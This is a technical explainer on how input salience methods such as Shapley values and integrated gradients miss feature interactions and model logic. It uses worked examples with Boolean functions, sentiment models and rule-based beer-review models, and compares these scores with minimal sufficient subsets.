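# What input salience scores leave out: feature interactions, sufficient subsets and model logic

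## What a salience score is and what it is asked to explain

Input salience methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence, a score for how much it mattered to the output. Readers mostly see the scores as colours laid over a text or an image. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and designers of the methods have also had end users in mind, such as an eye specialist who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

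Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into positive and negative, is given the two-word film review "Hardly brilliant". Its output is −3 on a made-up scale where zero is neutral and anything below zero counts as negative. A salience method gives "hardly" a score of −3 and "brilliant" a score of 0. As the arithmetic below shows, these scores fit two different models. In one, "brilliant" makes no difference and the output depends on "hardly" alone. In the other, "brilliant" counts as praise and "hardly" turns the praise into blame. The two models would probably classify "Hardly terrible" differently.

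The same difficulty arises in real models. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word, on Yelp reviews, one of which contained the phrase "used to be my favorite". In a simpler model that only adds up word weights, "favorite" is strongly positive, in the 93rd percentile. Yet the four older scoring methods they ran on the LSTM rated the word neutral or highly negative. Their own method splits the network's output into a part that comes from a chosen phrase alone and a part that involves the words around it. It scored "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. These results need some caution, because the 93rd percentile comes from a different model, and the evidence that the LSTM itself treats the word as positive comes from the method the paper was proposing. Still, a single score for "favorite"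 has to combine the word's own effect with the influence of the words around it.

### Features, baselines and value functions

A feature is one part of an input that an explanation can refer to, such as a word, a pixel patch or a table column. A salience score, or attribution, is the number a method assigns to a feature to represent how much that feature mattered to one prediction.

Saying that a feature mattered requires a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline, the value that replaces a feature when a method treats it as absent. They use one because people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. Their baseline for image networks is a black image. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the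 network, with zeros, although no actual text corresponds to that input.

Salience scores can change with the choice of baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

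A value function extends this idea to groups of features. It assigns an output v(S) to every subset S of the features, with the features outside S removed or averaged out. For the second model of "Hardly brilliant", let the four values be:

- v(none) = 0
- v(hardly) = −1
- v(brilliant) = +2
- v(hardly, brilliant) = −3

Much of the field relies on tables like this one, though they are usually far too large to write down. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), 26 existing methods work by removing features, and each relies on such a function.

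### Three ways of producing scores

Gradient methods use the slope of the output, which is how fast it changes when a feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient. In a deep network, the output can flatten out, so that a decisive feature has a slope near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found a photograph of a reflex camera for which most of the high-gradient pixels lay beside or above the camera. When they blacked out those regions, the network's score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

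Removal methods take features out and record how the output changes. The simplest version deletes one word at a time. LIME, a widely used alternative, masks many random subsets of the words, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as the scores. Deleting one word at a time can easily give misleading scores when the prediction depends on a combination of words. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, but if the prediction requires both, deleting either one removes the whole effect.

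Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and v is the payoff. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In words: take each group of the other features, work out how much the output changes when feature i joins the group, and average those changes. The fraction with the factorials is the weight in the average. It equals the probability that, if one adds all the features in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added.

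The words in "hardly brilliant" can come in only two orders. If "brilliant" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to +2, a contribution of +2. If it comes second, the output falls from −1 to −3, a contribution of −2. The average is 0. "Hardly" contributes −1 when it comes first and −5 when it comes second, for an average of −3. These two averages are the scores from the opening example.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the family of methods that use Shapley values as salience scores. Calculating these values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so the methods usually approximate them. The paper's uniqueness theorem helped make Shapley values the standard choice. It shows that they are the only additive explanation in which the scores add up to the model's output, a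 missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. An additive explanation is a constant plus one term per feature, so the theorem covers only explanations that have no term for a combination of features.

Methods from the three families often disagree. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this example in 2017 and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a similarly wide disagreement over a film review. With the same pretrained language model, BERT, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score under one gradient method, the lowest under LIME and a middling one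 under integrated gradients.

### Filling in what is absent

Few models accept an input with missing features, so a value function has to fill them in, usually in one of two ways.

One way to fill in the absent features is to draw them independently of the present ones. The method keeps the features in S at their actual values, draws the rest from the whole dataset, and averages the outputs. The simplest version uses a single fixed baseline. The other way is to draw the absent features from their distribution conditional on the present ones, so that v(S) is the expected output given the values of the features in S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, then offer approximations that assume independence to simplify the calculation. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are.

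In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how the filling method can change a feature's score. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs, got a score of zero with independent filling. With conditional filling it got a share of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use. However, independent filling can create impossible inputs. If two features are always equal in the data, it still tests the model on cases where they differ, and the model's behavior in those cases was never constrained by training.

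Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they test this on two tasks. For a loan model, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of their scores, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent version. For a search among 1,000 genes, of which 40 determined a simulated drug response, the conditional version recovered more of the true genes. Since we are asking what a model does, independent filling is the more natural default. The scores were ambiguous even though all these models were linear, with no interactions between features, before any final conversion to a probability.

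### Interactions and sufficient subsets

An interaction is the part of the joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two features it is

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

In "Hardly brilliant" this comes to −3 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −4. The separate effects, −1 and +2, would add up to a mildly positive score of +1, but the combination lowers it by 4, to −3.

Shapley values include this −4 in the scores by splitting it evenly between the two words, which gives −1 − 2 = −3 for "hardly" and 2 − 2 = 0 for "brilliant". Sarpong and Commey explain why the split has to be even. If a payoff appears only when every member of some group is present, features outside the group contribute nothing and get nothing, while those inside are interchangeable and must share equally. Any value function is a weighted sum of such payoffs, so the same rule applies to every value function.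 The reader sees only the total for each word and cannot recover the +2 and the −2 from a total of 0.

An additive model, whose output is a sum of functions of single features, has no interactions under independent filling because the four terms cancel. Under conditional filling, they may not cancel. Suppose two features are always equal, with an average of zero, and the model uses only the first. Knowing either feature then determines the output, so v(1), v(2) and v(1, 2) are all the same, and the formula gives a non-zero "interaction" even though the model uses only one feature. An interaction, like a score, therefore depends on both the model and the value function.

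Another kind of explanation, the minimal sufficient subset, selects features instead of scoring them. It is a set of features that gives the same prediction when the rest are removed, but no longer does if any feature in the set is removed too. For "Hardly brilliant" the subset is "hardly" alone, since the score without "brilliant" is −1, which is still negative. Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets can pick out different features, and researchers disagree about which explanation is correct when they do.

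### Which features, how combined, by what rule

People who read salience scores tend to treat three questions as one: which features mattered, how they combined, and what rule the model follows. This is understandable, because in a linear model with independent filling, one answer covers all three. A feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so someone who knows the scores and the data can work out the coefficients. The features combine by addition, and the coefficients and a constant make up the whole rule.

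The answers differ for "Hardly brilliant". The scores of −3 and 0 are one answer to which words mattered, and the interaction of −4 describes how the words combined on this input. Neither determines the model logic, which is the rule or sequence of steps the model uses to get from input to output, including how it would treat other inputs. An interaction of −4 is consistent with a model that reverses any praise after "hardly" and with one that applies a fixed penalty to this pair of words.

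Bastings and colleagues describe a less artificial case from earlier research. Sentiment classifiers built on BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review, and the same words predict nothing when scattered or reordered. A person who saw all four words highlighted could probably guess the rule, but only because they already know what "3 out of 10" means. The scores don't show that the rule depends on the words being close together and in that order.

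### What salience researchers said about the limit

In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, listed an inability to capture interactions among the method's limitations. Their example was a molecule that binds to a site only if it has a certain structure, essentially a conjunction of particular atoms and particular bonds. They wrote that scores "have no way to represent these interactions". They regarded this as a limit of the problem statement, shared by every technique that attributes a prediction to the basic input features.

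Their 2017 paper, the standard reference for integrated gradients, is milder than the 2016 text, which had described something that no score per feature could do. The 2017 conclusion says only that this and other work had "not addressed" interactions and the network's logic, which a reader could take to mean that later work might. The paper also lists rule extraction among the method's uses. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, high scores on "total number" suggested a new rule, that questions containing this phrase ask for a numeric answer. But a person read the two highlighted words as one phrase and wrote the rule.

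Bastings and colleagues, who tested salience methods on models with deliberately planted shortcuts, describe the same limit. In the limitations section of a revised version of their paper, they call input salience a limited kind of explanation because "it does not reveal the logic of the model" or the interactions between features. They add that one can hardly hope to fully understand a deep network's prediction by looking only at the scores.

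The words "fully" and "only" do not rule out using scores as clues, sometimes to the very thing they cannot represent. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave several carbon atoms in one molecule the same score, 0.0043, although the atoms had different neighbours. The identical scores made them suspicious, and they found the cause by inspecting the network's architecture, which had too few layers to combine atoms properly with their surroundings.

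## Small functions that receive the same scores

Two features are enough to show that different functions can get identical salience scores. Let a and b each be either 0 or 1. The input to explain has both features at 1, the baseline has both at 0, and there are four functions to compare:

- AND outputs 1 if both features are 1, and otherwise 0.
- OR outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and otherwise 0.
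- The sum outputs 0.5a + 0.5b.
- Exclusive or outputs 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and otherwise 0.

Suppose a lender rates applicants from 0 to 1 using two inputs, a steady income (a) and a clean credit record (b). AND requires both, OR accepts either, and the sum is a points system that gives 0.5 points for each. All three give the top rating to an applicant who has both. An applicant who has only the steady income gets 0 under AND, 1 under OR and 0.5 under the sum.

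### Shapley values of the four functions

v(S) is the function's output when every feature outside S is set to 0. AND outputs 1 only when both features are 1, so v(none), v(a) and v(b) are all 0, while v(a, b) is 1. If a is added first, it contributes 0. If it is added after b, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and contributes 1, so its average contribution is 0.5.

Under OR, *a* contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, because *b* has already brought the output to 1. The average is again 0.5. Under the sum, *a* contributes 0.5 in either position. Under exclusive or, *a* contributes 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, because it takes the output from 1 back to 0. The average is 0, which is also the score under a function that always outputs 0.

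| Function | v(a) | v(b) | v(a, b) | a added first | a added second | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for b are the same, because all five functions treat the two features alike. Someone who sees an output of 1 and scores of 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell which of the lender's three policies produced them.

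The two columns of contributions differ between the functions, but averaging removes the difference. Saabas values, an older method for decision trees, use only the order in which the tree tests the features. With the same baseline, they would give the first and second features 0 and 1 under AND, and 1 and 0 under OR. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) criticises the method for this kind of result, because the features of an AND function play equal roles and should get equal credit. Averaging over the orders makes the scores fair in that sense, but it also makes them the same for AND and OR.

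People seem to share this sense of fairness. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small tree in which a patient's risk of a disease rises from an average of 20 to 80 when the patient has both a fever and a cough. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most often split them equally, as Shapley values do. But participants could see the tree, so the study didn't test whether someone who saw only "30 and 30" could work out that the tree required both symptoms.

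### Other ways of filling in absent features

The exact ties in the table depend on the baseline of 0. They disappear if v instead averages over the absent features, with a and b independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each feature then gets 0.375 under AND, 0.125 under OR, 0.25 under the sum and −0.25 under exclusive or.

But AND now receives the same scores as a different function, 0.75a + 0.75b − 0.5. The two functions also have the same average output and the same output for this input. When only one feature is 1, however, AND outputs 0 and the other function outputs 0.25.

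Scores can also cancel to zero when v averages over data. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a made-up college that admits applicants if g + d − 2gd is above zero, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is −1 or 1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero in the data, the Shapley values for the woman's rejection are 0 for both gender and department, so anyone using them to look for discrimination would miss it.

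### Integrated gradients on the same functions

Integrated gradients use slopes, so the functions must also be defined for inputs between 0 and 1. The simplest choices are the polynomials ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR, 0.5a + 0.5b for the sum, and a + b − 2ab for exclusive or. They match the four functions whenever a and b are 0 or 1.

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, a and b both equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for a is the average slope in the direction of a along this line:

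- For ab the slope is b, which equals t and averages 0.5.
- For a + b − ab the slope is 1 − b, which equals 1 − t and averages 0.5.
- For 0.5a + 0.5b the slope is 0.5 throughout.
- For a + b − 2ab the slope is 1 − 2b, which equals 1 − 2t. It falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0.

These scores are again the Shapley values. In a product of k features, all equal to 1, the slope for each feature is t to the power k − 1, which averages 1/k as t goes from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients also split the effect of a product equally. Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2016 that the straight line corresponds to Aumann–Shapley, a method from economics for sharing the cost of a project among its users.

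The agreement depends on the choice of polynomial. The function a²b also matches AND when the features are 0 or 1, but integrated gradients assigns ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b. So two networks that both compute AND can receive different scores, and a network that computes AND can receive the same scores as one that computes OR.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, show the problem within a single neural network that represents exclusive or. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) the same scores. Two effects cancel at (1, 1), whereas there is nothing to explain at (0, 0) because it is the baseline.

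### How Shapley values absorb interactions

For two features, the earlier example of "Hardly brilliant" showed that each Shapley value contains half the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general formula, which game theorists already knew:

φᵢ = own effect of i + ½ × (its two-way interactions) + ⅓ × (its three-way interactions) + … + 1/n × (the interaction of all n features)

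Feature i's own effect is v(i) − v(none). A three-way interaction is what remains of three features' joint effect after subtracting their own effects and two-way interactions. Interactions among larger groups are defined the same way.

Each feature's score is its own effect plus half the interaction. In AND, the own effect is 0 and the interaction is 1, so the score is ½. In OR, the own effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the score is again ½. The sum has an own effect of ½ and no interaction, so it also gives ½. In exclusive or, the own effect is 1 and the interaction is −2, so the score is 0.

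A feature can also get zero because its interactions cancel. Take the function ab − ac with all three features at 1. Feature a has no effect on its own, and its interactions are +1 with b and −1 with c. The scores are 0 for a, ½ for b and −½ for c. The function ½b − ½c gets the same three scores, although it doesn't use a. In ab − ac, neither b nor c has any effect when a is 0.

Ties like these matter to people who use scores to decide what to change. Kumar and colleagues compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at an input where every feature is 1, and each feature averages zero in the data. Both functions output 3, and every feature gets a score of 1 in both. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the first function's output to 4 and the second's to 5.

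### Counting what the scores leave out

With v(none) fixed, two features leave v(a), v(b) and v(a, b) free. These three values determine only two scores, so they can change in one direction without changing the scores. That change raises v(a) and v(b) by the same amount. Feature a then contributes more when it comes first and equally less when it comes second, so its average contribution stays the same. Raising both values by 0.5 turns AND into the sum, and raising them by 1 turns AND into OR. Raising them by 1 also turns the function that always outputs 0 into exclusive or.

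The same count works for any number of features n. Once v(none) is fixed, a value function has 2ⁿ − 1 free values but only n Shapley values. Shapley values are linear in v, and additive functions alone can produce every possible set of n scores. The scores therefore determine n dimensions of v and leave the other 2ⁿ − 1 − n undetermined.

| Features | Free values | Scores | Dimensions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
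| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,048,555 |

Kumar and colleagues describe the same loss geometrically. They treat Shapley values as the result of a projection that maps many different value functions to the same Shapley values.

Changing the weights in the average wouldn't solve the problem, since any n scores that are linear in v miss at least as many dimensions. Deleting one feature at a time separates the four functions, with scores of 1 for AND, 0 for OR, 0.5 for the sum and −1 for exclusive or. But with three features, the deletion scores are all zero for both OR and majority vote, because removing one feature changes neither output.

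Real models may use few of these dimensions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a small number of interactions often drives a language model's output. If so, a short description can capture nearly all of the value function, but it has to specify the interactions that matter, and the n scores don't identify them.

Another objection is that scores can be computed for more than one input. For the input (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 0 under AND, and 1 and 0 under OR, which is enough to distinguish the two functions. However, the outputs for that input, 0 under AND and 1 under OR, already distinguish them without any scores.

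### When the scores do recover the function

For additive models, the scores leave nothing out. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with independent filling, each feature's Shapley value equals the value of that feature's own function minus the function's average. This holds even if the functions are curved and the features are correlated. With conditional filling, the features must be independent.

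They also checked the result on a trained additive model, using Kernel SHAP, a common way of approximating Shapley values. When they plotted one feature's scores for many inputs, the points lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for that feature. Anyone who knows a model is additive can therefore use such plots to work out its rule, one feature at a time.

The scores for a single prediction can't establish whether the model is additive. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose testing this separately by training an additive model on the same data and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. If it does, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset. I would put more weight on reproducing the predictions, since equally accurate models can work differently.

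How often a model would pass depends on the kind of data. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four tabular datasets. The additive models did fairly well, though a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. The gap can be much wider for images, as Enouen and Liu found when they tried to classify birds with additive models.

A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input based on the most similar training examples, had a very high degree of interaction in Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison. Yet its rule can be stated in one sentence, and each prediction can be explained by showing the neighbours.

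### Adding a score for each pair

The most direct remedy is to report the interaction as a number of its own. The formula v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none) gives:

- AND: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
- OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- Sum: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0
- Exclusive or: 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

All four functions now have different values. A positive interaction means that the features' joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that it is smaller. For two features, the interaction and the two Shapley values together determine the whole table of v.

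Lundberg and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that feature scores "cannot directly represent interactions". Their SHAP interaction values extend the formula to more than two features. For each pair, they compute the interaction with every set of other features present, take a weighted average, and assign half to each feature in the pair. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its halves from all the pairs it belongs to.

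This remedy requires many more numbers. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a text of 100 words has 4,950. For ten features, the 10 scores and 45 pair values cover only 55 of the 1,023 dimensions, so different functions can still receive the same 55 values. Methods that include larger groups need even more numbers, and the computation required grows quickly.

Computing pairwise values also requires deciding how to handle three-way and larger effects. In the product abc with all features at 1, the whole effect of 1 is a three-way interaction. SHAP interaction values give each pair a total of ½ and each feature a main effect of −⅙. The Shapley–Taylor index instead gives each pair ⅓ and each feature 0. Both sets of numbers add up to 1. The negative main effects in the SHAP values might lead a reader to conclude that each feature lowers the output, although no feature ever does in this function.

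Bordt and von Luxburg show that the two methods agree, at least with independent filling, if the model has no interactions among more than two features. But some methods differ even on a single pair. Janizek and colleagues' integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients a second time, to the scores. For the product ab, this gives a total of ½ to the pair and ¼ to each feature, whereas SHAP interaction values give 1 to the pair. Integrated Hessians still distinguish the four functions, with pair totals of ½, −½, 0 and −1.

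A less demanding option is to add a warning to each score. Kumar and colleagues' Shapley residual for a feature is zero if the feature adds the same amount whatever else is present. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are non-zero, so their scores do not represent independent effects. Each residual is a list of numbers, and Kumar and colleagues report its overall size in their experiments. That size is the same for AND and OR, so it shows that an interaction exists but not which kind.

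### Negation

Kang and colleagues illustrate negation with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model classifies as positive. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Masking "never" turns the prediction negative, so the positive score for "fails" doesn't mean the model treats the word as praise.

In a made-up example, suppose the rest of the sentence gives an output of 0, "never" or "fails" alone lowers it to −1, and the two together raise it to +1. The interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Each word's Shapley value is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, the same as in a model where each word alone is mildly positive. If the interaction were listed separately, the reader would see two negative words and a strong positive effect from the pair.

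Janizek and colleagues used pairwise values to compare two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". The first, a pretrained transformer, was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive. It had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" was negative. The second, a simpler network trained from scratch, was 97.6% confident that the sentence was negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The pairwise values suggest that the second model failed because it hadn't learned this negation.

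Murdoch and colleagues argued in 2018 that word scores miss how phrases build meaning. Besides the phrase "used to be my favorite", they studied film reviews in which people had labelled the sentiment of each phrase. They looked for reviews that contained a long phrase of the opposite sentiment, such as praise for an actress in a negative review. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a method separated positive from negative phrases, their own method, contextual decomposition, reached 0.74, against 0.61 for the best of the four older methods.

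The 87% doesn't prove that integrated gradients misdescribed the network. Each phrase's score was the sum of its word scores, which included the words' shares of interactions with the rest of the review. A positive phrase can therefore get a negative total. The comparison also assumes that the network classifies phrases roughly as people do.

Their work on negation is closest to the pairwise formula. They took the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. These differences clearly separated negations that produce praise from those that produce criticism. When they computed the same differences by deleting words, the two groups overlapped around zero.

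However, contextual decomposition also requires choices about how to share credit. It divides the output of each non-linear step in the network among a few terms by averaging over their possible orders, which Murdoch and colleagues compare to approximating Shapley values. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, describes the result as only an approximation because words interact non-linearly. It adds that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with the surrounding words can introduce further error.

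## Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets on rule-based models

Unlike pairwise values, which add more scores to an explanation, minimal sufficient subsets use no scores. Comparing these subsets fairly with Shapley values requires models whose workings are known, which rules out most neural networks. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, therefore wrote models consisting of a few rules. The models rate reviews from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and a difference of at least 0.1 counts as a real difference in sentiment. Camburu and colleagues conclude that one prediction can have two correct explanations, and that sometimes neither fully shows how the model decided.

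### The two conditions

Let m(x) be the model's output for the full input x, and m(S) its output when only the features in S remain. A set S is a minimal sufficient subset if it meets two conditions:

- m(S) = m(x), or almost so: the features in S alone give the same output as the full input.
- m(S′) ≠ m(x) for every smaller set S′ contained in S.

Without the second condition, the full input would always qualify.

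Occlusion removes a word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, while deletion cuts it out and closes the gap. If a model has a rule for the phrase "very good" and the review is "It was very long but good", deleting "long" and "but" creates that phrase. Occluding them doesn't, because the placeholders still separate "very" and "good".

"The same output" can also be defined in more than one way. Camburu and colleagues compare exact scores, so 0.7 and 0.9 are different outputs. By contrast, the earlier subset for "Hardly brilliant" only had to keep the output negative.

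### "Very good", "nice" and "good"

The first model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

The first review is "The movie was good, it was actually nice." The model returns 0.7 because of "nice". "Nice" contributes 0.7 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added after "good", because it then raises the output from 0.6 to 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. "Good" contributes 0.6 when it is added first and nothing after "nice", so its Shapley value is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is "nice".

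The Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3 don't show that "nice" alone is enough to reach 0.7. A model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same values, but it would need both words to reach 0.7. The minimal sufficient subset does show that "nice" is enough, but not that the review would still get 0.6 without it.

The second review is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Three words matter, and the model's outputs for the partial reviews are:

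| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| nice | 0.7 |
| nice, very | 0.7 |
| nice, good | 0.7 |
| very, good | 0.9 |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". It excludes "nice", even though the Shapley value of "nice" is about three times that of "very".

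The six possible orders explain the ranking. "Nice" contributes 0.7 in the three orders where it comes before "good", and 0.1 in the order "good", "nice", "very". "Very" contributes nothing until "good" is present, and then adds only 0.3, or 0.2 if "nice" is also present.

### Where the difference comes from

A Shapley value is an average over partial inputs, so "nice" gets credit for the effect it would have without "very good", even though it has no effect on the rating of the full review. A minimal sufficient subset only has to reproduce the output for the full review, where "very good" makes "nice" unnecessary.

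In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) calls Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation and minimal sufficient subsets a pointwise one. The labels are a little too tidy, because a search for a sufficient subset also runs the model on partial inputs. Both methods can start from the same table of model outputs on these inputs. Shapley values average the differences between rows, while the subset search looks for the smallest sets of features that give the same output as the full input.

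That match can be strict or loose. If a user only cares whether the review counts as positive, meaning a score of 0.5 or more, the second review has two minimal sufficient subsets, "nice" alone and "good" alone, and "very" is no longer needed. So the original subset leaves out "nice" because the score had to be exactly 0.9.

The two kinds of explanation often agree. For "The movie was good", both pick out "good", and Camburu and colleagues suspect that such cases have hidden the difference. They point out that the papers on L2X and INVASE, two methods that select subsets, compare them with Shapley methods on artificial datasets where the important features are known. The two kinds of explanation happen to agree on those datasets, but the papers don't mention this.

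### Three models of beer reviews

The other examples use three models that share a set of rules. The words "taste", "smell" and "appearance" name aspects of a beer. Six words have sentiment scores: "amazing" scores 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1. Each sentiment word belongs to the nearest aspect word, and occluded words still count towards the distance. If an aspect has several sentiment words of the same sign, it takes the score of the strongest one. If their signs differ, the model adds up their scores and keeps the total between −1 and 1. The taste and smell models each return the score for their own aspect. The overall model adds up the scores of all aspects and keeps the total between −1 and 1.

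The taste model gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, and "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" would have been enough for that score. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing". They are misleading about redundancy because they don't show whether the model needs both words of praise or just one. The two minimal sufficient subsets, "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing", show that either word is enough, provided that the method returns both subsets.

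The overall model gives a score of 1 to "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." The good smell adds 0.6 and the bad taste subtracts the same amount. Camburu and colleagues list one minimal sufficient subset, "amazing" and "appearance". It does not show the cancellation, because a group of words with no net effect can always be dropped.

The Shapley values do include the other words but distort their roles. The published values are 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". They don't show that "good" and "bad" cancel exactly, and they make "taste" look much less important than "smell", although the model treats all aspects alike. Calculating the values directly from the rules gives somewhat different figures (0.63 for "amazing", 0.33 for "good" and −0.30 for "bad"), but "taste" still gets only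 0.03 and "smell" 0.15.

The low score for "taste" is related to how a sentiment word attaches to a different aspect word when its own is missing. Without "taste", "bad" attaches to "smell" and cancels "good" there, so the output stays at 1. Without "smell", "good" attaches to "appearance", where the stronger "amazing" overrides it. This leaves nothing to offset "bad taste", so the output falls to 0.4.

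The same rule creates two more subsets that Camburu and colleagues don't list. If only "amazing" and "smell" remain, "amazing" attaches to "smell" and the output is again 1. "Amazing" and "taste" work the same way.

Removing words to compute Shapley values can distort the scores. The smell model gives −0.3 to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" because "peculiar" is the word nearest to "smell". The minimal sufficient subset is "peculiar" and "smell", which describes well what the model did. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". They make "Tastes" appear twice as important as "peculiar", and "horrible" about as important as "peculiar", even though the model ignores the taste when it rates the smell.

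The partial reviews cause the problem. When "Tastes" is missing, "horrible" attaches to "smell" and the output drops to −1. Adding "Tastes" back raises the output to 0 or −0.3, depending on whether "peculiar" is present, so "Tastes" gets credit for the increase.

If "horrible" is replaced by "amazing", the output is still −0.3 and the minimal sufficient subset is still "peculiar" and "smell". But the Shapley value of "Tastes", computed from the rules, changes from 0.26 to −0.33, because the word now stops the model from applying "amazing" to the smell. Camburu and colleagues report a smaller change for this word, to 0.02. With either value, changing the opinion about taste changes the Shapley values for a prediction about smell.

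Removing words can also create spurious sufficient subsets. For example, the taste model is given "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The paper prints the output as 0.6, but the rules give 1, and the published Shapley values also add up to 1. There are two minimal sufficient subsets: "Tastes" with the first "amazing", and "Tastes" with the second. The second subset is spurious because the second "amazing" describes the smell in the full review and can only attach to "Tastes" once "smell" is removed. The Shapley values distinguish the two uses of "amazing", with 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

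This subset meets both conditions but still gives the wrong reason for the prediction. One sign of this is that adding "smell" lowers the output from 1 to 0. Stricter definitions would exclude this subset because they require a subset to produce the same prediction whatever values the other features take.

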